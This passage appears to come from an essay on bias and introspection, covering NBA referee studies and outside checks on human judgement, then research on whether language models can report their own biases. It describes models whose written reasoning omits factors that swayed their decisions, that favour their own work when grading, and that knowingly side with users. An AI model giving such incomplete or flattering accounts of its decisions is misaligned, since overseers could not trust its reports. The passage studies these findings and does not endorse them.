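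Remembering the last few decisions wouldn't help much either. The evaluator might have admitted 6 of the last 10 men and 4 of the last 10 women. An unbiased evaluator who admits half of all candidates would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. With 100 men and 100 women, the chance of a gap at least as large as 60 to 40 is below 1 percent. The evidence becomes convincing only over a long series of decisions, most of which are too old to introspect on.

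A tendency is much like a character trait, which people probably can't introspect directly. An internalist might say that the tendency is nevertheless in the evaluator's mind, so a better introspector could find it. God could have given the evaluator a mind large enough to make all 200 decisions in a minute and hold them together in attention. That evaluator might notice the gap at once, but would still miss biases that showed up only over longer series, unless its attention had no limit. If limited attention is part of what makes us the creatures we are, then there are some biases that God could not have made *us* able to introspect.

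This limit doesn't apply to every bias. Kishore reports that, for Kelly, a single departure from a norm of objectivity can be enough for bias. An evaluator who knowingly lets a donor's phone call settle one application has broken such a norm, and can know it by remembering why they made the decision. The evaluator with 200 borderline candidates has no such memory, and would have to go back to the files and count.

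## How can people assess their own judgement instead?

Going back to the files and counting is an outside check, a test for bias that doesn't rely on introspection. The best-studied example comes from the National Basketball Association (NBA), where economists found that referees treated players of their own race more favorably. The referees did so despite constant monitoring and feedback on their performance, according to an early abstract of the research quoted in *Racial bias in basketball fouls* (Gelman, 2007).

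### What the referees' records revealed

Black and white players tend to play different roles, so one group may commit more fouls than the other even if the referees are fair. Price and Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, accounted for this by checking whether this difference changed with the race of the three referees. If the referees were fair, it should not have changed much, because the league assigns them without regard to race. But players received more fouls when the referees were of the other race.

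In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) estimated that in the 1991 to 2002 seasons, players received 0.18 more fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game, when all three referees were of the other race than when all three were of their own. This was about 4 percent of the average number of fouls. The raw figures for the next four seasons follow the same pattern. White players received 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes when none of the referees were white and 4.67 when all three were, while black players received 4.40 and 4.23. The gap between the groups was 0.73 fouls with no white referees and 0.44 with three, a difference that would be very hard to notice on the court.

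According to BYU News' *Study*, a summary from Price's university, no single referee stood out as more or less biased than the others. A referee who audited only their own calls could hardly have found the bias anyway. The estimate of 0.18 fouls rests on about 259,000 records, each of one player in one game, and its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) is 0.062. A referee works about 60 games a season with around 20 players in each, which makes 1,200 records. If precision depends on the number of records in the usual way, the standard error for one season would be

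0.062 × √(259,000 / 1,200) = 0.91,

or five times the size of the bias. After 20 seasons it would still be about 0.2. So a referee could learn from the research that referees tended to favor their own race, but not whether they did so themselves.

The New York Times put the finding on its front page on May 2, 2007. The NBA criticized the research and released its own study, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Study indicates racial bias in NBA refereeing* (2007) reported. Wolfers later saw the NBA's material and said the league's statistics agreed with his, according to Bleacher Report's *Previously Established Racial Bias in NBA Officiating Has Vanished, Study Says*.

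Pope and his colleagues used the publicity as a natural experiment. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the women's league, the WNBA, whose referees had heard the news about NBA referees. The table shows the extra fouls called on a player when all the referees were of the other race, per 48 minutes in the NBA and per 40 in the WNBA.

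| League | Seasons | Extra fouls | Significant at the 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 1991–2002 | 0.182 | Yes |
| NBA | 2003–2006 | 0.230 | Yes |
| NBA | 2007–2010, after the publicity | −0.0002 | No |
| WNBA | 2004–2006 | 0.106 | No |
| WNBA | 2007–2010, after the publicity | −0.258 | Yes |
| WNBA | 2011–2014 | 0.218 | No |

In the NBA the bias vanished, although the change from one period to the next was significant only at the 10 percent level. Pope and colleagues checked whether the league might have caused the change. Referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, new referees were no less biased, and the share of racially mixed crews hardly changed. League officials said they had not discussed the research with referees or altered their training. Pope and colleagues concluded that individual referees had probably changed how they made decisions. They were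 more cautious in the published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), adding that players may have adjusted or that the league may have put pressure on referees.

WNBA referees showed no clear bias before the publicity. Afterwards they called *fewer* fouls on players of the other race, but the effect wore off within a few years. The evidence for this overcorrection is fragile because the effect was statistically significant when human raters classified people's race from photographs (p = 0.046) but not when an algorithm did (p = 0.205).

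If the overcorrection was real, it also makes it less clear what happened in the NBA. The estimates fell in both leagues, by 0.23 fouls in one and 0.36 in the other. Perhaps referees in both adjusted their calls in the direction the news suggested, and the NBA estimate ended up near zero because referees there had started out biased. Someone who learns that people like them tend to have a certain bias knows which way to adjust, but not how far or whether they need to adjust at all. To find out, they would have to measure their decisions before and after adjusting.

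Game statistics also omit the fouls that referees miss. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, could study these because the NBA now reviews the last two minutes of close games on video and publishes a verdict on each decision. In 15,978 decisions from 2015 to 2019, they found no racial favoritism in the fouls that referees called. But in the 2024 version of the study, they report that a player was 27 percent more likely to get away with a foul if the referee was of the same race, a bias that an audit of called fouls alone would have missed. From month to month, referees adjusted only their rate of wrong foul calls, which are more noticeable than missed fouls.

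The same video reviews showed a bias toward the home team. In *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, Pelechrinis (2022) calculated that home teams benefited from about 142 more wrong decisions than chance would explain in the 2015 to 2019 seasons, but only about 9 more in the next three seasons. The pandemic emptied the arenas for part of those three seasons, but the league had also begun to let coaches challenge calls. The reviews would have detected the bias whether it lay in the referees or in the arena, so someone who only wants to detect such a bias doesn't need to settle which.

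### Which check for which bias?

The referee studies worked because everyone agreed that race should make no difference and there were many similar decisions to compare. Biases that don't meet both conditions need different checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | A lasting tendency to overrate some people and underrate others | Decisions whose results nobody sees |
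| Calibration scores, which compare stated probabilities with what happened | Overconfidence, and estimates that are regularly too high or too low | Unfair decisions based on accurate estimates |
| Blinding | The influence of a fact, if one compares judgements made with and without it | Other facts that carry the same information |
| Matched cases | How far one feature changes a person's decisions | Features that nobody thought to vary |
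| Asking others | Patterns that seem reasonable to the person who produces them | Opinions that the others share |
| Considering the opposite | Arguments that the person overlooked | Evidence that never reached them |
| Samples from elsewhere | Evidence that misrepresents the world | Faulty reasoning about good evidence |

Ms. O, who turned Mary down without knowing why, would probably learn most from matched cases. Psychologists have often used this method on groups. In a 1998 experiment that Colombe and colleagues describe, white raters judged the content of a poorly written essay more favorably when they thought its author was black. To test Ms. O individually, a colleague could take 40 old applications, copy each one with the name changed from a woman's to a man's or the reverse, and slip both versions into her pile months apart. Suppose she rates the two versions differently every time,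 and rates the man's higher in 28 of the 40 pairs. An unbiased evaluator would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 2 percent of the time.

Forty pairs are enough because the two applications in each pair are otherwise identical. A referee never sees the same foul twice with only the player's race changed, which is one reason referees need so many more records.

Mr. T would fail the same test, but this wouldn't change his mind, because he thinks women really are worse at mathematics. He needs records of how applicants did later, including the women he rejected. If many of those women did well at other universities, he would have evidence that his judgement was poor by his own standard.

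Blinding is better at preventing bias than at detecting it. In *Blinding to circumvent human biases*, Hertwig and colleagues (2023) explore it as a way for individuals, institutions and algorithms to contain the harm biases do. An evaluator who never learns an applicant's gender can't react to it directly. Dr. R already works this way, but women still lose out because fewer of them can prepare for the test. To detect this problem, Dr. R would have to find out who gets to prepare. Checking calibration would not necessarily reveal it, because the scores may accurately predict who will do well on the course.

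Considering the opposite means arguing against one's own first judgement. Ballantyne cites a warning from psychologists that this can backfire, leaving people more convinced they were right. One plausible reason is that most people struggle to think of many objections to their own view and take the difficulty as a sign that there are few good ones. If so, looking for two strong objections would be wiser than trying to list ten.

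People can also train themselves to be less biased in general. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced bias scores by at least 32 percent right after play and at least 24 percent two months later. The video reduced them by at least 19 percent both times. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes, which may be why it worked better. However, people with a large blind spot seem to benefit less from such training. The training also targeted errors in reasoning, so it would not show people what information their newspaper had left out.

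### Seeing one's own decisions as someone else's

People may make excuses for what they find even in a good record of their own decisions. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* that people make fewer excuses for decisions they think are not their own.

Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* describes the method. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings using relevant information, such as star ratings, shown alongside irrelevant details, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested their race. The researchers then showed them a summary either of their own ratings or of ratings by an algorithm trained on theirs, and explained which bias might have affected the ratings. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings, even when the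 ratings attributed to the algorithm were really their own, and even when they could earn a bonus by agreeing with another participant who had judged the same ratings.

Participants saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people, and the effect was greatest among those with the largest blind spot. They thought star ratings had influenced the algorithm no more than they had been influenced themselves, so they were not judging it more harshly in every respect. In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They made more corrections when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, and this made the final ratings less biased.

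This fits the earlier finding that people judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their behavior. Someone who believes their own ratings came from an algorithm can't excuse a biased pattern by remembering good intentions. People can't knowingly deceive themselves this way, but a colleague could mix a person's past decisions with other people's, remove the names and ask that person to look for bias in each set. The researchers also told participants exactly which bias to look for, which is help that people seldom get in ordinary life.

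Asking other people directly has a similar advantage, but people can overestimate how biased others are, as they did in the blood donation experiments. Ballantyne adds that they tend to attribute behavior to someone's character when the situation caused it. A critic's accusation or a friend's reassurance is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Working with people unlike oneself evidently changes one's judgement too, but not always for the better. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that black referees stopped favoring black players when both of their fellow referees were white. White referees, however, favored white players only when both of their fellow referees were black.

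### When may we dismiss people who disagree?

If people can't rule out their own biases by introspection, they also have less reason to ignore their opponents. For example, Ana, who supports a higher minimum wage, thinks that Ben opposes it because he is biased, so his disagreement doesn't lower her confidence. Ballantyne calls this kind of reasoning *debunking* and argues that we are seldom entitled to it.

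One way to debunk starts from the premise that we are not biased ourselves. If we and someone else have the same evidence and similar ability, and one of us has gone wrong because of bias, it must be the other person. The reasoning is valid, but anyone who knows about the blind spot has reason to doubt the premise. Ballantyne compares such a person to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet who works out how much fuel she has left. A shortage of oxygen can ruin her reasoning without her noticing. Even if she rechecks the sum carefully, she should be much less confident in it until she has independent evidence, such as a reading from an oxygen detector.

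Ballantyne adds a real case from the physiologist J. S. Haldane's experiments. Two scientists planned to spend an hour in a chamber at very low air pressure. Onlookers saw that they were blue, shaking and barely able to stand, and raised the pressure. The notes from inside the chamber include a barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

We can also debunk people by pointing to something that tends to bias them. If the man beside you at a music contest says Aksel played best and turns out to be Aksel's father, you can reasonably discount his opinion. But he might also be a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism. To debunk him fairly, you would have to look for facts like this as well as for the family connection, and Ballantyne doubts that people usually do so for their opponents. You would also need to be sure that nothing similar was biasing you.

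A simple model shows what this means for Ana's confidence. Suppose that she and Ben disagree about a yes-or-no question and that exactly one of them is biased. The unbiased person has an 80 percent chance of being right about such questions and the biased one only 50 percent, and their errors are independent. If *c* is Ana's confidence that Ben is the biased one, then the probability that she is right is

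0.8*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*).

She should be 80 percent confident in her answer if she is certain that Ben is the biased one, 50 percent if she has no idea which of them it is, and 62 percent if a good outside check makes her 70 percent sure that it is Ben. If she uses introspection to conclude that she isn't the biased one, she ends up 80 percent confident without justification.

Ballantyne doesn't conclude that we must always give way. We can still dismiss Aksel's father, or researchers paid by an industry with a stake in their findings. The argument applies mainly to disputes between informed people where neither side has decisive evidence. These include disputes over many of the questions people care about most.

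### What if the check is skewed too?

Haldane's onlookers could help because they were breathing normal air. A third scientist inside the chamber would have been no use. Checking one's judgement against records and colleagues may fail for the same reason, since they often come from the surroundings that led to the mistakes.

In the earlier example, Nora's newspaper reports every failed shop run by members of a minority group but only half of the successful ones. Suppose another 20 members of the group open shops the following year. Nora gives each a one-in-three chance of success, while her neighbor Paul gives each an even chance. As before, 10 succeed and 10 fail, so the newspaper reports 5 successes and 10 failures.

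Both of them decide to check their calibration using the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better.

| Source of outcomes | Nora's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (5 successes, 10 failures) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Town's business register (10 successes, 10 failures) | 0.28 | 0.25 |

If they take the outcomes from the newspaper, Nora seems perfectly calibrated, since a third of the reported shops succeeded. She also scores better than Paul, even though his forecasts were right. If they use the register instead, Paul scores better. Calibration is a good check only when the outcomes come from a source that the newspaper's policy does not affect.

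Nora's other options divide in the same way. Colleagues who read the same newspaper will agree with her, and ten of them provide no more evidence than one. If she considers the opposite, she may start to wonder how the newspaper chooses its stories, but she will still have only its stories to go on. Matched applications would reveal that she treats the group's members differently, but she could reply that she has evidence for doing so. Blinding her to each borrower's group would stop her estimate from doing harm, because she couldn't apply it, but it wouldn't correct the estimate.

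An independent source can help even if it is biased. If Nora walked around town with a notebook, she would find the 10 shops that survived and none of those that closed. Her notebook alone would suggest that every shop succeeds. But if she listed every shop that appeared in either her notebook or the newspaper, she would have 10 successes and 10 failures, which is correct. The combined list is complete because each source includes the shops that the other misses.

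An AI system is not automatically an independent source either. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

The referee research has a blind spot of this kind. Price and Wolfers compared crews with one another, so they could detect only biases that differed between black and white referees. If all referees had been equally prone to calling too many fouls on black players, the comparison would not have detected it. The video reviews could in principle reveal such a bias if the reviewers didn't share it.

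In the hardest cases, the bias changes the outcomes themselves. Suppose every lender in town refuses loans to the group, and the lack of money cuts its success rate from one half to one third. The register now matches Nora's estimate. Both the register and her forecast are accurate, but the register doesn't show how the shops would have done with loans. To find out, someone would have to lend to a random selection of the group's members or look at a town where lenders treat them equally. If neither is possible, Nora has no way to check how much harm her refusals did.

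### Where looking inward still helps

Introspection can help people decide when they need an outside check. Ballantyne quotes an example from Ehrlinger and colleagues in which a parent umpires a children's baseball game and is likely to realize how hard it was to call a third strike on their own child. The umpire can't tell by introspection whether the call was wrong, but noticing the reluctance is a good reason to have someone else review the call, or to let another umpire take over next time.

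Calibration scores also depend partly on introspection, because people consult their own confidence when they state a probability. Introspection can also suggest what to test. A person who remembers feeling irritated by an applicant's accent has a reason to vary accent across a set of matched applications and see whether their judgements change.

The check is still worth doing when someone finds no such motive. *Implicit Bias and the Idealized Rational Self* (Berenstain, 2018) discusses experiments suggesting that people rely more on bias in hiring when they feel more objective. An evaluator who looks inward, finds nothing and feels reassured might therefore judge the next applicant less fairly.

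Ballantyne recommends borrowing recusal, in which deans and journal editors step aside from decisions they might not make impartially. But people can't always be trusted to decide when to step aside, so Ballantyne suggests that better methods would exclude them at the right times. A rule that no one may judge a relative's application does this without requiring anyone to notice a feeling. Introspection is more useful for conflicts that no rule anticipates, such as an old grudge that only the evaluator knows about.

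## Can an AI system report its own biases?

On the traditional view of bias, as Johnson describes it, you can find out whether someone is biased by asking them. Employers and lenders who use AI to judge applications could likewise ask the AI whether it is biased. The AI would probably be a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of human writing, and it would answer fluently. But that writing often includes people's descriptions of their own minds, and the model can imitate them whether or not they match anything inside it.

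### What introspection could mean for a language model

A language model processes text through layers of simple calculations. Training fixes the weights, which are the numbers that govern these calculations. Each layer also produces numbers called activations, which change from word to word. If a model has anything like a passing thought, it is a pattern of activations, while a lasting tendency such as a bias would have to be in the weights.

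*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective, including accuracy. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase from its training. This dependence must also run inside the model, so a model that infers its state by rereading its earlier answers doesn't qualify.

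The last condition is that the model must represent that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having first registered anything about itself.

These conditions don't require a model to have what researchers call privileged access, which means knowing more about itself than an observer could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of why this further requirement matters. When a model seems able to report its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, its report follows the style of the text it has just produced. A different model that reads the same text can guess the temperature just as well. Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing people the same way, by comparing their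 self-reports with an observer's guesses.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models by creating an internal state and asking about it. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while it responded to a message explaining that researchers might plant a thought and asking whether it detected one.

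When Lindsey planted a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported it and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported a planted concept before producing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted concept. If half of all trials had contained one, its accuracy would have been 60 percent, even though it would have detected only 20 percent of the planted concepts.

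The planted patterns might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it still answered no. So Opus 4.1 apparently had some access to its own activations, though it usually failed to use it. In one trial with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Any reader could see the influence that the model denied, as with the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right.

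The warning about planted thoughts also affected the results. When Lindsey left out the warning and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 percent of trials with a planted concept and 20 percent of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the concept. People who check themselves for bias don't usually get such a warning either.

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the objection that models may only be detecting that something is abnormal, since they can't reliably tell interference with their activations from interference with their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favorable, identifying internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model locates it, even though the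 visible text stays the same.

However, an ability to detect anomalies would help little in finding biases, because a bias is part of how a model normally works and so produces no anomaly to detect.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state associated with pain in AI models. The state changed the models' behavior, and the researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the answer formed. Yet the models reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. After further training, a model could name the state without error.

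### Knowing oneself or knowing one's kind

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested for introspection without planting anything in the models. They used pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gives each sentence a probability, which researchers can read directly if the model is open, and the difference shows which sentence it favors. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored each answer.

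If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen without introspection if the other model is very different. A study of 21 open models therefore included near-twins, which differ only in the random numbers their training started from. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no evidence of introspection.

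The models did well at both grammar tasks, so they had understood the questions. They seem to have answered from a general knowledge of English that similar models share. Psychologists have asked whether people can predict their own word-pairing results better than a stranger can. Comparing a model with a very similar one is a stricter test, which can't be run on people because nobody can find two participants with almost the same mind.

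Earlier work had been more positive. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues point out that differences between the models could explain this. The advantage also didn't extend to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), one of the behaviors that someone worried about bias would most want a model to predict.

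Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether accurate reports have the right cause in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences. For example, it might learn to pick quiet, cheap washing machines for Gregor Samsa, although the training never stated how much noise or price mattered to him. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The experiment resembles the one in which people chose homes and reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

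Early in training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After three times as many training steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. In two of them, the reports tended to correlate negatively with the choices.

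The researchers then estimated which components contributed to a model's choices and which to its reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same. This suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same internal preferences as the choices. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably show whether an individual model's reports are accurate. Even a perfect report wouldn't show whether the weights were reasonable.

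*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), it is still unsettled whether models have this access without special training.

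### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, and an employer might hope to find any bias there. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated way to find factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
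2. A language model rewrites each application in two versions that differ in one feature, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila". Another check discards features whose rewrites changed something else as well.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision flipped and test whether the flips mostly went one way.
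5. A language model checks whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs cites the feature. If it does so in more than 30 percent of them, the researchers drop the feature. They call what remains an unverbalized bias.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 pairs of applications. In 60 pairs it would interview the woman but not the man, and in 20 the man but not the woman. The net effect is 4 percentage points in favor of women, and a fair coin would split 80 tosses that unevenly less than once in 10,000 times. If the model's reasoning cites gender in only 10 of the 80 flipped pairs, this is an unverbalized bias. Testing many features would produce some false discoveries, so the researchers require stronger evidence for each feature when they test more.

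They applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many of these seven models had each kind of unverbalized bias, with the range of effects in percentage points.

| Task | Applications | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 favored women (2.8 to 5.1) | 5 favored applicants with signs of being Black, such as their names (2.7 to 5.1) | 1 favored Spanish speakers (4.0) |
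| Loans | 2,500 | 5 favored women (1.5 to 2.8) | 2 favored minorities (2.0 to 6.0) | 3 favored proficient English (2.1 to 4.8), 2 a formal tone (3.3 to 4.4) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 favored women (2.6 to 6.0) | 4 favored minorities (2.6 to 5.8) | None |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debts, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Each might look sensible on its own, much like an honest evaluator's reasons for rejecting one borderline candidate and admitting another.

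The method seems fairly dependable. When the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favor certain applicants, the method found 34 of the 40 planted biases, and it correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model stated openly. The individual results are less certain, since only 67 percent of the detected biases had 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other features of the applications may have affected the direction of the biases. The hiring task used only one job, software engineer, and the results might differ for nurses.

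They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is wrong. On Kelly's account, deciding whether there is a bias at all requires that judgement. Favoring women for loans probably breaks a genuine norm, but speaking Spanish might be a good reason to hire someone for certain jobs.

The shoppers denied an influence, which is different from failing to mention it. This study examined only the reasons that the models volunteered. It counts race as mentioned even if a model writes that race is "not a factor", so it excludes the closest equivalent to a shopper's denial. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, and it sometimes called them irrelevant in loan decisions. A model that called race irrelevant while race swayed its decisions would not appear on the list.

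### Asking a model to correct itself

Researchers have also asked models about bias more directly. *Could you be wrong* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that most models which pass explicit tests of bias still produce racist and sexist associations in a word-pairing task. When asked how its answer might be wrong, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations and explained it. This is useful to someone reading the answer, but it isn't good evidence of introspection, because the word pairs were already in the text and another model or a person could have recognized the stereotypes in them.

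Asking for reflection can also make some biases worse. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small models descriptions of people that varied in 12 respects, such as race, age and weight. They measured how much these details changed the pleasantness associated with the person in the models' activations. After an instruction to avoid stereotypes, this variation fell by at least 73 percent on average in each model. But in every model, the bias for some social categories grew, which the overall improvement doesn't show.

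Ms. O should ask herself what she would have decided about Mary if she hadn't known that Mary was a woman. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, came closest to studying this question. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both much older than the leading models of late 2026, on 65 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither gender nor race.

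They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Adding race and gender moved Qwen's answers by 1.34 on average, enough to take a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 percent. GPT-4.1's answers moved by 3.85 on average, enough to take the same 50 percent chance to 98 percent. Part of this movement was systematic, and both models tended to favor Black people. But not all of it is bias in Kelly's sense, because the averages include shifts in both directions.

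The researchers then tried several instructions. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the same model's answers to the blinded version.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

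The instructions often reduced the models' tendency to favor particular groups, but all of them moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking the models directly what they would have decided had the worst effect. So the models could not tell what difference the information had made, even though this was a fact about their own behavior.

Letting a model consult a copy of itself worked much better. The model could send the case, without race and gender, to a fresh copy that had never seen the original, and read the copy's answer. When left to do this themselves, the models consulted a copy in at most 35 percent of cases, and Qwen usually left in words like "he" or "she". Christian and Mazor therefore gave the models answers to properly blinded cases. The models mostly adopted these answers, and the bias toward particular groups was no longer detectable.

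Christian and Mazor found something similar with sycophancy. In 60 disputes between a user and someone else, both models tended to side with the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to do so made it side against the user, which resembles the possible overcorrection by referees in women's basketball. When GPT-4.1 could see the answer of a copy that didn't know which person was the user, it followed that answer 83 percent of the time if it favored the user and 76 percent if it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this sycophancy "knowing". That may be too strong, since a model can see the copy's answer without recognizing that it is departing from it to please someone. But other people can at least see the departure by comparing the two answers.

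### Can models judge their own work?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models tested fell short of those standards, including the two in the title, which top Epoch's capabilities index. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

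A model may give itself high scores because its work is good or because it scores all work generously, so high scores alone don't show that it favors itself. Suppose a model gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and a rival's 7. If an independent judge gives them 7 and 6, the model is generous to both but doesn't favor itself. If the judge gives both 7, the model favors itself by one point. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical version of this comparison and finds that some models overrate their own answers and those of other models in the same family.

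Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that advanced capability did not reduce this favoritism and could make it worse. The human blind spot was likewise no smaller among people with greater cognitive ability.

The independent judge is often another AI, which may share the error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior. AI judges' ratings of that behavior agreed with the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings did not. Several AI judges would not solve this problem if they all shared the bias, like Nora's colleagues, who all read the same newspaper.

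### The same program in two places

Johnson's example of an automated evaluator, MatGPT, shows how a program can be biased without anything like a prejudiced belief. It favors applicants who resemble successful past students, most of whom were men. It can favor men without a record of anyone's gender by relying on a proxy, a feature that tends to go with gender. For example, if many of the successful students had belonged to a school computer club, it might learn to favor applicants who had too.

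Suppose Hill University and Lake University use identical copies of MatGPT, which recommends every applicant who belonged to a computer club. Each university receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally able. The clubs around Hill mostly recruit boys.

| University | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 700 | 200 |
| Lake | 450 | 450 |

If equally able applicants deserve an equal chance, the program is biased against women at Hill but not at Lake. Yet the two copies have the same weights, and the same activations when given the same application. Both could accurately report that they relied heavily on club membership and not at all on gender. Researchers who understood every weight would find the same rule in both copies, but they still would not know who joins computer clubs near Hill.

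Applying Kelly's externalism to AI is an inference that none of these experiments tested. But it doesn't require imaginary duplicates like Nora and Leo, because companies routinely run identical copies of a program in many places. If MatGPT gave Hill and Lake the same answer about whether it was biased against their female applicants, the answer would be wrong for one of them.

An internalist could say that the program is unbiased but Hill's *use* of it is biased. This reply is more attractive for a program than for a person, because nobody needs to decide whether MatGPT deserves criticism as a thinker. It also makes less practical difference, because Hill wants to know whether the program treats its applicants fairly, and on either view neither the program's self-report nor its weights can show this.

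Other biases would be present wherever the program was used. A program that marked applicants down for having a woman's name would be biased at both universities. Most of the gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found are of this kind, because the rewrites changed little more than names and pronouns. The preference for formal writing in loan applications may be more like the preference for club members. It puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage only if they tend to write less formally than other applicants. The researchers measured how much tone affected the models' decisions, but not which groups write formally.

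A model might work some of this out if someone told it where the applicants came from. It may have learned from its training data that computer clubs in some regions recruit mostly boys, and it could warn Hill. The warning would be useful, but it would come from knowledge about schools, and a different model could give the same warning.

### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

A researcher can run an application through a model, change the name, and run it again without the model remembering the first version. Christian and Mazor point out that this makes it possible to measure bias in a single decision, which is impossible with people. Matched applications would reveal only Ms. O's general tendency. If the model's output is partly random, one changed answer could be due to chance, but comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids this problem.

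Researchers can also test models on far more cases. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications for each feature and had the model decide on each application twice, which gave them matched pairs that the basketball referees' records did not contain.

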